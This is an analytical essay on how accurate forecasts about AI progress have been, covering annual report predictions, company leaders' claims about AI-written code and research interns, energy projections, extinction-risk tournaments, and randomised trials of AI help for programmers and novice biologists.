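The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review published by the investment firm Air Street Capital, has a longer record. Each edition since 2018 has ended with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

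These percentages are hard to interpret without probabilities, because getting half of your predictions right is extraordinary if the events were unlikely and terrible if they were nearly certain. The firm says most of its predictions are about unlikely events. This seems true of some, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, but the firm both chooses and grades the predictions.

Up to the 2024 edition, the report's predictions were most accurate on what AI companies and their customers would do, scoring 75% with half credit included. It scored only 38% on investment, but made just four predictions on that subject. Many of the predictions it missed came true later than expected. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which happened but took longer. The report also underestimated investment in humanoid robots,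 which it predicted would fade.

### Skill or persistent optimism

AI has advanced quickly in every year these records cover, so a habit of predicting rapid progress could explain the successes in every record.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. They did not score better, even though progress was fast that year. They averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, against 0.059 for the others, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The gap is easily small enough to be chance ($p=0.39$), so the two groups were probably about equally accurate.

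This is good evidence that extra optimism did not improve forecasts within the survey. It is weaker evidence about optimists and sceptics in general, because 90% of the respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, so the comparison was mostly between people who expected fast progress and people who expected very fast progress. Respondents may also disagree about when such machines will arrive because they disagree about what benchmarks prove. In that case, accurate benchmark forecasts can't show who is right about the timing.

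Simple optimism also doesn't explain their errors well. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey. Compared with other respondents, they did especially well on Cybench, where the median forecast was too low, and on public concern, where it was too high. Expecting more of everything would have helped them on the first question and hurt them on the second. But their worst results came from predicting too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. Their colleague Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, though he kept his own entry anonymous for that reason.

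During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland also pushed back their forecast dates for advanced AI, and by August 2026 they had moved them slightly earlier again. People with a fixed belief in rapid progress would have had no reason to push the dates back.

FrontierMath forecasts allow a rough comparison between AI Digest's respondents and LEAP's panelists. According to Todd, most LEAP panelists forecast a lower score for the end of 2026 than the AI Digest median for the end of 2025. The AI Digest respondents were clearly closer, but optimists would do better on this kind of question even without special skill, and the accuracy of the AI Digest median was partly luck.

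The number of respondents makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all 421 forecast the same year and the benchmarks tend to rise together. If the score gaps on any two benchmark questions have a correlation of 0.7 (an assumed value), the five questions provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones. The 15 predictions in the first grading of AI 2027 would provide about as much evidence as 2.3 independent predictions, even if the correlation were only 0.4.

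More surveys like the 2025 one will add evidence about forecasters' accuracy only slowly if AI advances rapidly every year. A year in which progress stalled would be far more informative, since it would show whether these forecasters could predict a slowdown.

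## Predictions by AI companies and official bodies

AI company leaders also expect fast progress. They can see models that nobody outside has tried, but they have products and shares to sell. Their predictions of what AI would soon be able to do have tended to come true late, if at all, and they expected AI to disrupt jobs sooner than it has. Official bodies have much less of a track record because they usually publish ranges or scenarios without probabilities.

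### What company leaders have predicted

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI forecasts companies issue, or how many of them can be scored. Few of the best-known ones can, because they lack a probability, a deadline or a measurable outcome. In a rare exception at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 50%, according to InformatiqueNews' *Le patron d’Anthropic, Dario Amodei, nous fait froid dans le dos*. Even this forecast is little evidence of his skill, because a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not AGI arrives by then.

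These predictions and plans at least have a rough deadline:

| Source and date | Prediction or plan | Deadline | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed | An AI safety researcher |
| Amodei, same event | In twelve months, "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" code | March 2026 | Unclear | A technology blogger |
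| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), April 2025 | On one project, "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI" | April 2026 | Unknown | Nobody outside Meta |
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed | An anonymous website |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), October 2025 | "We think it is plausible" to have "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |
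| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most or all of a software engineer's work in six to twelve months | January 2027 | Open | |
| Amodei, May 2026 | A one-person company worth $1 billion | End of 2026 | Open | |
| Anthropic's growth plan | Revenue and usage grow tenfold in a year | 2026 | About 80-fold, annualised, in the first quarter | Anthropic |

None of these predictions came with a probability, and some are hard to prove wrong because they use words like "may", "maybe" and "plausible". Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) reported Zuckerberg's remark, but Meta does not seem to have published a figure for the project.

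The verdict on Musk comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It is well supported, because in July 2025 the best AI systems still failed an Olympiad problem that a few of the teenage contestants solved.

### Amodei and 90% of the code

Amodei made his prediction about code at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. Later that week, a photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) left out his "may" and reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code within a year.

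Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry, he was clearly wrong, as ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded. About seven months after the prediction, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied a more lenient test, counting only Anthropic's own code. It estimated that AI was producing roughly half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Including scripts that people run once and throw away might have brought the whole company close to 90%, but most people wouldn't count those.

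This estimate relies partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it. But the writer had no obvious wish to play down AI, since he puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%.

Amodei, however, told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his own prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Several journalists reported only the first answer.

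Redwood's writer also tried to score the prediction. He took "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, with perhaps a 65% chance of success within six. On that reading, Amodei gave the actual outcome a 35% chance, for a Brier score of 0.42 and a log score of 1.05, and a 50% forecast would have scored better on both.

The writer had predicted that Amodei would be wrong. He guesses that his forecast would have scored slightly more than one bit better than Amodei's, meaning that he would have given slightly more than twice the probability to what happened. He therefore thinks he would have put the chance of a miss somewhat above 70%. This is one of the few cases where an outsider and a company leader forecast the same quantity for the same date. The outsider was more accurate, but he reconstructed both probabilities afterwards.

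It is harder to say when AI began writing 90% of the code, if it has. Redwood's writer expected this to take 9 to 15 months. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an Anthropic engineer's claim that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. In June, Anthropic said only that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Either the two figures measure different things or the engineer was exaggerating.

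Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), planned in the expectation that Amodei's prediction would look laughable at its twelve-month deadline, instead concludes that he was too glib but not far wrong. It suggests that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code by then, though this is a guess rather than a measurement.

Even an accurate forecast of AI's share of code says little about how much faster programmers work. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of an engineer's time (an invented figure) and AI does 90% of it at no cost in time. The engineer can then do

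$$\frac{1}{1-0.4\times 0.9}\approx 1.6$$

times as much work, because the meetings, planning and checking take as long as before. Redwood's writer similarly guesses that 90% AI-written code at Anthropic would less than double its engineers' productivity, partly because AI makes it cheap to produce a lot of code of little value. One reader found this surprisingly low and would have expected at least a fourfold gain.

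### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set a clear deadline for its automated research intern but defined the result less clearly. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Altman announcing the goal in October 2025, along with a goal of "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the planned system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI".

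On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day a person worked.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers now rely heavily on agents, but weaker evidence that the agents work like interns. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Most interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim, but calling such work "automated" is generous. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

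OpenAI published more than it had to. Fortune (2026) called its account unusually granular, and OpenAI described its own measurements as preliminary. But OpenAI also set the goal, defined it, collected the data and announced the result. An independent judge using a definition fixed in October 2025 might have reached the same result. There seems to be no outside forecast of the same milestone, so it is unknown whether outsiders would have predicted it better.

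### Growth plans

Some company predictions cost money if they are wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that if the company bought computing capacity on the assumption that revenue would grow tenfold in a year, and revenue grew only fivefold or the growth came a year late, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

Anthropic planned for tenfold annual growth, which proved far too low. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic CEO says first one-person £740 million AI company could emerge* reports Amodei saying that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, they roughly tripled in three months ($80^{1/4}\approx 3.0$), while tenfold annual growth would have multiplied them by about 1.8. Anthropic then ran short of capacity and agreed to use a SpaceX data centre with more than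 220,000 Nvidia processors.

A cautious plan can be sensible even if the planner expects faster growth. Let $c_o$ be the cost of buying one unit of capacity too many and $c_u$ the profit lost by having one too few. A company should buy enough to cover demand with probability

$$\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}$$

If an unused unit costs three times as much as a missing one, the company should plan for a level of demand that it thinks it has a 75% chance of exceeding. Anthropic's tenfold figure may therefore have been well below Amodei's median forecast. Nobody outside the company knows what costs he had in mind.

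No outside forecast of Anthropic's growth in that quarter is available. The closest comparison is the AI 2027 scenario, in which the largest AI company has $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. The company's plan and one of the most bullish outside scenarios were both too low, which counts against the idea that AI companies always exaggerate.

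### Jobs and the wider economy

AI company leaders have had to retract more of their predictions about jobs. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* quotes Altman as "delighted to be wrong", because he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by now. In August 2026 he admitted a broader mistake, saying "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He had thought GPT-4 would quickly upend software businesses, and he blamed the delay on inertia, since people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way (Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*).

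Outside forecasters did better than Altman on employment. Todd and most other forecasters had predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment by now, and the Yale Budget Lab has found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI. Nobody can calculate how much better they did, because Altman never said how many jobs he expected to disappear.

Amodei's prediction about jobs is more specific and not yet resolved. At Davos, he said that half of junior white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. The Decoder describes an earlier warning of his as covering half of *all* white-collar jobs. If both reports refer to the same prediction, anyone grading it in 2031 will first have to establish which jobs he meant.

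In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says he thinks people in the industry have clearly been right that AI would get much better very fast, but he sees little sign so far that it is transforming the world, as they also claim. Customers are paying AI companies far more than even Anthropic planned for, which complicates this a little, but that spending has not yet had much visible effect on total employment.

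### Were the leaders only slightly too optimistic?

Todd wrote in October 2026 that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb was that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

OpenAI's prediction of a research intern fits Todd's rule if one accepts the company's own judgement. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code may also fit, but only if it is judged on Anthropic's own code. His outer deadline was six months, so the rule allows until September 2026, and AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May. Todd's range is also wide, covering both predictions that came true on time and those that took three times as long as promised.

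The rule is much less accurate for Musk's predictions. Marcus recalls in *Promises are cheap* that Musk promised in 2019 that there would be a million robotaxis in 2020, and later moved the date to 2026. Altman's expectations about jobs haven't come true either, even late.

Predictions like these are easy to leave out when estimating a typical delay, because they have no arrival date. For example, three predictions might each have a deadline of six months. Two come true after 9 and 15 months, and the third still hasn't after 24. The two successes took 12 months on average, but the average for all three is at least 16. Todd's rule is a reasonable guide to how late successful predictions tend to be, but not to how many predictions will fail altogether.

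The rule also becomes ambiguous for longer deadlines, because six-month predictions can't show whether leaders' timelines stretch by up to a factor of three or slip by up to a year whatever the deadline. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes this to include AI that could advance AI research without human help, at least as fast as people do now, and counts the deadline as about 16 months from October 2025. If timelines stretch by up to a factor of three, powerful AI could arrive as late as autumn 2029. If they slip by up to a year, it would arrive no later than early 2028.

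Todd's ranking of leaders above experts and superforecasters is less secure than his finding that most people underestimated AI. The leaders chose their own topics and often gave no numbers, while LEAP's panelists had to answer whatever the organisers asked. The groups remain far apart on the largest question, whether superintelligence is imminent. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings that it is.

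### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

The best reason to listen to AI company leaders is that they have information outsiders lack, such as test results months before release and how much computing power the next model will use. This information should help them most in predicting capabilities over the next year or so, where their record looks best. It helps much less in predicting how quickly other businesses, such as insurers, will reorganise their work around AI.

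AI companies can also make some of their predictions come true. OpenAI decides how much its researchers spend on agents, and by August the median researcher was using over $600 worth a day at the prices it charges customers. Redwood's writer suspects that Anthropic's staff use Claude partly to learn how to get the most out of it and to test their own product, which raises the share of AI-written code without making anyone much more productive. Hitting a target of this kind shows that a company can carry out a plan, which is useful to know, but not that it can forecast events it doesn't control.

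Critics who discount AI leaders' predictions usually cite commercial interest. Marcus argues that leaders face no penalty for bold predictions, which help support valuations such as Tesla's, at nearly 400 times earnings. His argument holds for public remarks, but not for computing contracts that could bankrupt the company if its predictions are wrong.

Self-interest does not always favour the boldest prediction. The Decoder observes that Altman and Amodei became calmer about AI's effect on jobs just as their companies were preparing to go public. By contrast, the technology commentator Ed Zitron thought Altman could hardly have picked a worse time to admit that his timelines had been too ambitious. An admission that might put off investors is more credible than one that might reassure them. But with so few remarks to go on, it is easy to find a selfish motive for any of them.

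Amodei's summary of his own record shows why it is hard to hold anyone to a vague prediction. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin may be reasonable for a view he has held since 2017, but it is too wide for his predictions about the next three to six months. He also conceded that he might not have foreseen how far ahead AI would get in coding.

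Critics also choose predictions selectively. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so its success rate will be zero however well anyone forecasts. It still contains useful warnings. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. AI Forecast Ledger includes successes, and one in five of its settled predictions came true, but it picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme.

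One of its failures is Geoffrey Hinton's claim, made while he worked for Google, that within five years AI would "do better than radiologists". Marcus replies that the number of radiologists keeps growing. That is a good argument against Hinton's advice to stop training them, but employment figures don't measure whether AI reads scans better than radiologists do.

Fewer people remember the bold predictions that were nearly right. According to Todd, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

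### Official projections

Official bodies' numerical predictions are mostly about things they already measure, such as electricity use. In January 2024, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated that data centres and cryptocurrencies had used about 460 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2022. It projected that they would use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026.

In April 2025, the IEA put data centres alone at 415 TWh in 2024 and projected 945 TWh for 2030. At a steady growth rate, that implies

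$$415\times\left(\frac{945}{415}\right)^{2/6}\approx 546$$

If cryptocurrencies use about 110 TWh in 2026, as they did in 2022, the total would be roughly 656 TWh, just above the bottom of the range projected in 2024.

This compares one projection with another rather than with a measurement, so it can't settle how accurate the IEA was. The IEA's range was also wide, which made it easier to hit, and the IEA didn't say how likely it thought the outcome was to fall inside it. No outside forecast is directly comparable. LEAP's experts expected AI's electricity use to rise roughly sevenfold by 2030, while the IEA's figures imply a rise of about 2.3 times from 2024. But the IEA was counting all data centres, most of which were not running AI in 2024, so both could easily be right.

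Statistical offices tend to measure AI adoption rather than predict it. The US Census Bureau comes closest to predicting it by asking firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. Anyone can compare the answers with what firms report six months later, but this tests how well firms predict their own AI use, not how well the Bureau predicts adoption.

### Why official reports prefer scenarios

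Governments usually avoid forecasting how capable AI will become. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the science for governments. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described experts as divided over whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and did not estimate how likely each was. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science described five scenarios for 2030, which it stressed were not predictions. In some, AI is powerful and hard to control, while in another it disappoints.

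There are good reasons to leave out probabilities. About 30 countries nominated advisers to Bengio's report, and the advisers would probably struggle to agree on a single probability. An average would also hide their disagreement, which ministers need to know about. The UK scenarios were meant to help officials check whether a policy would still work in very different circumstances. A scenario with a 5% chance can be worth preparing for, but many readers would ignore it if they saw the number.

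Probabilities are also hard to assign to vague scenarios, as the dispute over LEAP's rapid scenario showed. An official body would have to define its scenarios much more precisely to give meaningful probabilities.

The lack of probabilities also protects the institution, since nobody can show that it was wrong. But without probabilities, it is hard for the institution to learn from its mistakes, for others to decide how far to trust its next report, and for governments to set priorities. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage, but only if progress is extremely rapid. It is worth buying if the chance of such progress is above 5%. A minister who knows only that experts consider such progress possible can't decide whether to buy the safeguard, because they could mean 1% or 20%.

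Official bodies could publish some probabilities alongside their scenarios. They could privately ask each contributor how likely AI is to reach a particular benchmark score or time horizon by a set date, then publish the spread of answers without names. The contributors wouldn't have to agree, and some of the answers could be scored within a year or two.

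## Forecasts of AI risk and harm

Official bodies rarely estimate the probability that AI will do serious harm, but superforecasters and domain experts have done so since at least 2022. Nobody can yet score their forecasts of human extinction by 2100. Their forecasts of when AI will acquire a dangerous ability, such as expert skill in virology, are easier to check because a test can settle them within a few years. Forecasters have also predicted how much AI would help people with particular kinds of work, which researchers then measured in two randomised trials. They expected AI to reach expert skill in virology at least five years later than it did, but in both trials they greatly overestimated how much AI would help.

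### Extinction by 2100

When the XPT ended in October 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist gave it 3%, about eight times as much. The gap was not peculiar to AI:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Nuclear specialists were also more worried about nuclear weapons than the superforecasters were, by almost the same factor. People who study a danger may learn things that make it more alarming, or they may have chosen to study it because it already alarmed them. For AI, the second explanation is hard to dismiss because of how the organisers recruited participants. They advertised partly through blogs and Twitter, and 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where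 concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The superforecasters also saw AI as a danger. They put the chance that it would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2.13%, about half their estimate for nuclear weapons. Both groups also prioritized AI for extra resources. For someone deciding whether to spend more on AI safety, the eightfold disagreement about extinction may therefore matter less than it seems.

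Not all skilled generalists give low numbers, so estimates of AI risk depend on which good forecasters one asks. Samotsvety, the forecasting team that Steinhardt paid for a MATH forecast, put the chance of AI escaping human control and taking over by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. This isn't directly comparable with the XPT figures, because only 13 people contributed and a takeover might not kill anyone. But the definitions alone probably don't explain a gap between 25% and 2%.

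Estimates of extinction risk may also depend on the format of the question. When the XPT's organisers asked members of the public for odds ("1 in 10,000") instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who have thought more about the subject or about probabilities. That seems right, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be far larger than the gap between the two groups. Since both groups answered in the same format, the ranking of their estimates is more trustworthy than either estimate.

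### Arguments that changed few minds

Karger's *Forecasting existential risks* (2023) reports that the XPT's months of debate produced "minimal convergence of beliefs". Some participants later blamed the format, saying that superforecasters and experts were already tired from months of work when they met, and that complicated disagreements were hard to resolve in a comment thread. One participant had kept wanting to set up calls.

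Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that participants were looking for support for what they already believed rather than weighing the evidence properly. People who do this won't be moved by good arguments from the other side, especially if they won't live to see their forecasts proved wrong. Two findings support this explanation. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

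The first of those findings also makes the disagreement hard to settle. If the worried and unworried groups expect much the same from the next three years, events in those years can't show which group is right about 2100.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive exercise, an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. They discussed the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which here included extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median therefore went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times.

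The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds, but the ones they found accounted for little of the disagreement (Rosenberg, 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*). The study can't show how open-minded people in general are about AI, because its 22 participants were chosen for their strong disagreement. But it does make tiredness and clumsy comment threads less convincing as the whole explanation for the XPT's result.

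### Why a good short-run record does not settle the long-run question

A group's good record on short-range questions is a reason to trust its long-range estimates only if there is evidence that people who are accurate about the near future hold distinctive views about the distant one. This applies both to trusting the AI specialists' 3% estimate because they were closer on the XPT's benchmark questions and to trusting the superforecasters' 0.38% because they earned their title by being right about geopolitics.

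After 38 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. On this evidence, someone's accuracy on the short-run questions is no reason to trust their extinction estimate more or less.

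The result is weaker than it sounds, however, because the test could easily have missed a real relationship. Scores on a limited set of questions are partly luck, and luck dilutes a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. Suppose that the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, and that skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores (both invented figures). The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates is then only 0.15. With 169 participants, that is roughly the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, so the institute would miss the relationship about half the time.

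The questions were also mostly about topics other than AI, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judgement about AI. The participants also varied little in skill, since the organisers had picked nearly all of them for their expertise or their forecasting record. If the XPT had included many poor forecasters, a relationship might have appeared, but it might only have reflected some participants' carelessness across all the questions.

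Even a strong correlation would leave the argument incomplete, because benchmark forecasts cover only how soon AI becomes capable. Extinction also depends on whether very capable AI would do something catastrophic and whether people could stop it, and no resolved XPT question tested either.

The superforecasters' answers suggest that this second part matters more. Their estimate of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed that AI as capable as people, or with an economic effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive by 2070. Quadrupling 0.38% gives about 1.5%, so even a superforecaster completely convinced by the surprising benchmark scores that such AI was coming might still give an estimate well below the specialists' 3%, which did not assume its arrival. Most of the disagreement seems to be about what advanced AI would do, and benchmark scores are weak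 evidence about that.

### Scoring a forecast that will not resolve in time

A forecasting tournament cannot reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal that preceded the XPT, therefore called for a new kind of tournament that would keep strict scoring for short-run questions and try other methods for the rest.

The XPT mainly relied on reciprocal scoring. In a simple version, a participant who predicts $r$ for a group whose median turns out to be $m$ loses

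$$(r-m)^2$$

If a participant thinks the others are well informed and trying to be right, the participant's best guess at the others' median is also their best guess at the truth. The method then encourages the same careful thought as an ordinary scoring rule. It stops working when a participant believes the group is wrong. Someone who privately thinks the risk is 10% but expects the group to say 1% scores best by answering 1%, so it makes sense to ask separately for people's own beliefs.

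A reciprocal score, which measures how well someone predicts others' forecasts, partly rewards having typical opinions, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median is 1%. Someone who believes 1% and assumes that everyone agrees gets a perfect score. Someone who believes 20% and adjusts halfway, to 10%, gets a poor score, even if 20% is the right answer. The XPT participants with the best reciprocal scores tended to give the lowest estimates of AI risk, but this doesn't necessarily show that they had better judgement in general.

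The 2021 experiment that supported reciprocal scoring does not remove this worry, because it could measure accuracy only on questions that soon had answers. Most people have been wrong about such questions before and can correct for it, but nobody has comparable experience with extinction.

Another approach is to ask people in advance how a particular result would change their estimate of a distant risk, and then wait for the result. This can show whether people revise their estimates as they said they would, though not whether the final estimate is right. Two studies of biological risk allow a rough version of this check.

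### A virology test that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes what the institute called the largest study of expert views on how AI might help people make biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. For each of 13 capabilities, the participants then estimated that chance again, assuming AI had reached the capability by early 2026, and predicted when AI would reach it.

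One of the capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to troubleshoot experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

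The forecast was only a few months old, and it was off by at least five years. The institute says both experts and superforecasters made this error, so it doesn't show that either group has better judgement. AI Digest's respondents had made a similar mistake about OpenAI's rating for biological risk.

The estimates of danger are much harder to assess. These are the experts' medians for the chance of such an epidemic in 2028:

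| Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Such epidemics are so rare under both estimates that ten years without one would only slightly favor the lower estimate. The chance of a decade without one is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%.

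The figures can still be checked against each other. Write $E$ for the epidemic and $C$ for AI passing the test in time. A consistent forecaster's answers satisfy

$$P(E)=P(C)\,P(E\mid C)+P(\text{not }C)\,P(E\mid\text{not }C)$$

If $P(E)$ is 0.3% and $P(E\mid C)$ is 1.5%, then $P(C)$ can't be more than 20%. Someone with the median answers must have thought it unlikely that AI would pass the test by early 2026, which fits the late dates that most participants gave. (Medians of a group need not obey the rule exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

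The second and third rows of the table are harder to reconcile, because the experts' median forecast of risk was higher if AI scored well on a written test than if half of all non-experts could make a live virus. The medians come from different questions and are close enough that their order may be noise, or the experts may have taken a high test score as a sign that AI could also help trained scientists. Still, the order suggests that the experts meant something like "several times riskier" rather than exactly 1.5%.

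### Experienced programmers who expected to be faster

An AI that passes a test may not help people much in practice. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025 to find out whether AI tools made programmers faster. Sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well. They listed their tasks first, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

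The researchers also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of them at leading AI companies, and paid them for accurate predictions. The table gives the average expected change in the time a task takes when AI is allowed:

| Source of estimate | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
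| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The economists forecast that AI would cut a two-hour task to about 73 minutes, but the measured effect implies that it would take about 143. The experts and the programmers both wrongly expected AI to save time, and the programmers still believed it had after doing the work. They were not simply bad at judging time, since they predicted the length of individual tasks fairly well.

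Machine learning experts forecast no better than economics experts. The programmers' forecasts were more accurate than either group's, perhaps because they knew how little a chatbot would understand about their projects. The trial did not include superforecasters, so it does not show whether they would have been more cautious.

One trial with 16 people is limited evidence for discounting expert opinion about AI and work. The true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for newer projects or for people working on unfamiliar code. The result may also have gone out of date quickly. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less, though neither result was clearly different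 from zero.

Those figures are probably too low. Some programmers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The experts' forecast of a 38% saving was clearly wrong for the tools they were asked about, but it may prove to have been only premature, like some of the AI company leaders' predictions.

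Self-reported speedups do not solve the problem. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would mean taking 67% less time. Respondents also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The comparison is imperfect because the trial had different participants and measured speed rather than value. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, and METR suspects that this is because they had the earlier trial in mind.

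### Novices in a biology laboratory

A second trial tested whether AI could teach an untrained person to make a virus, the fear behind the biological-risk study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters off. The researchers gave everyone goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

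Before the results came out, 77 people forecast them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The last column divides the success rate with AI by the rate without it:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
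| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

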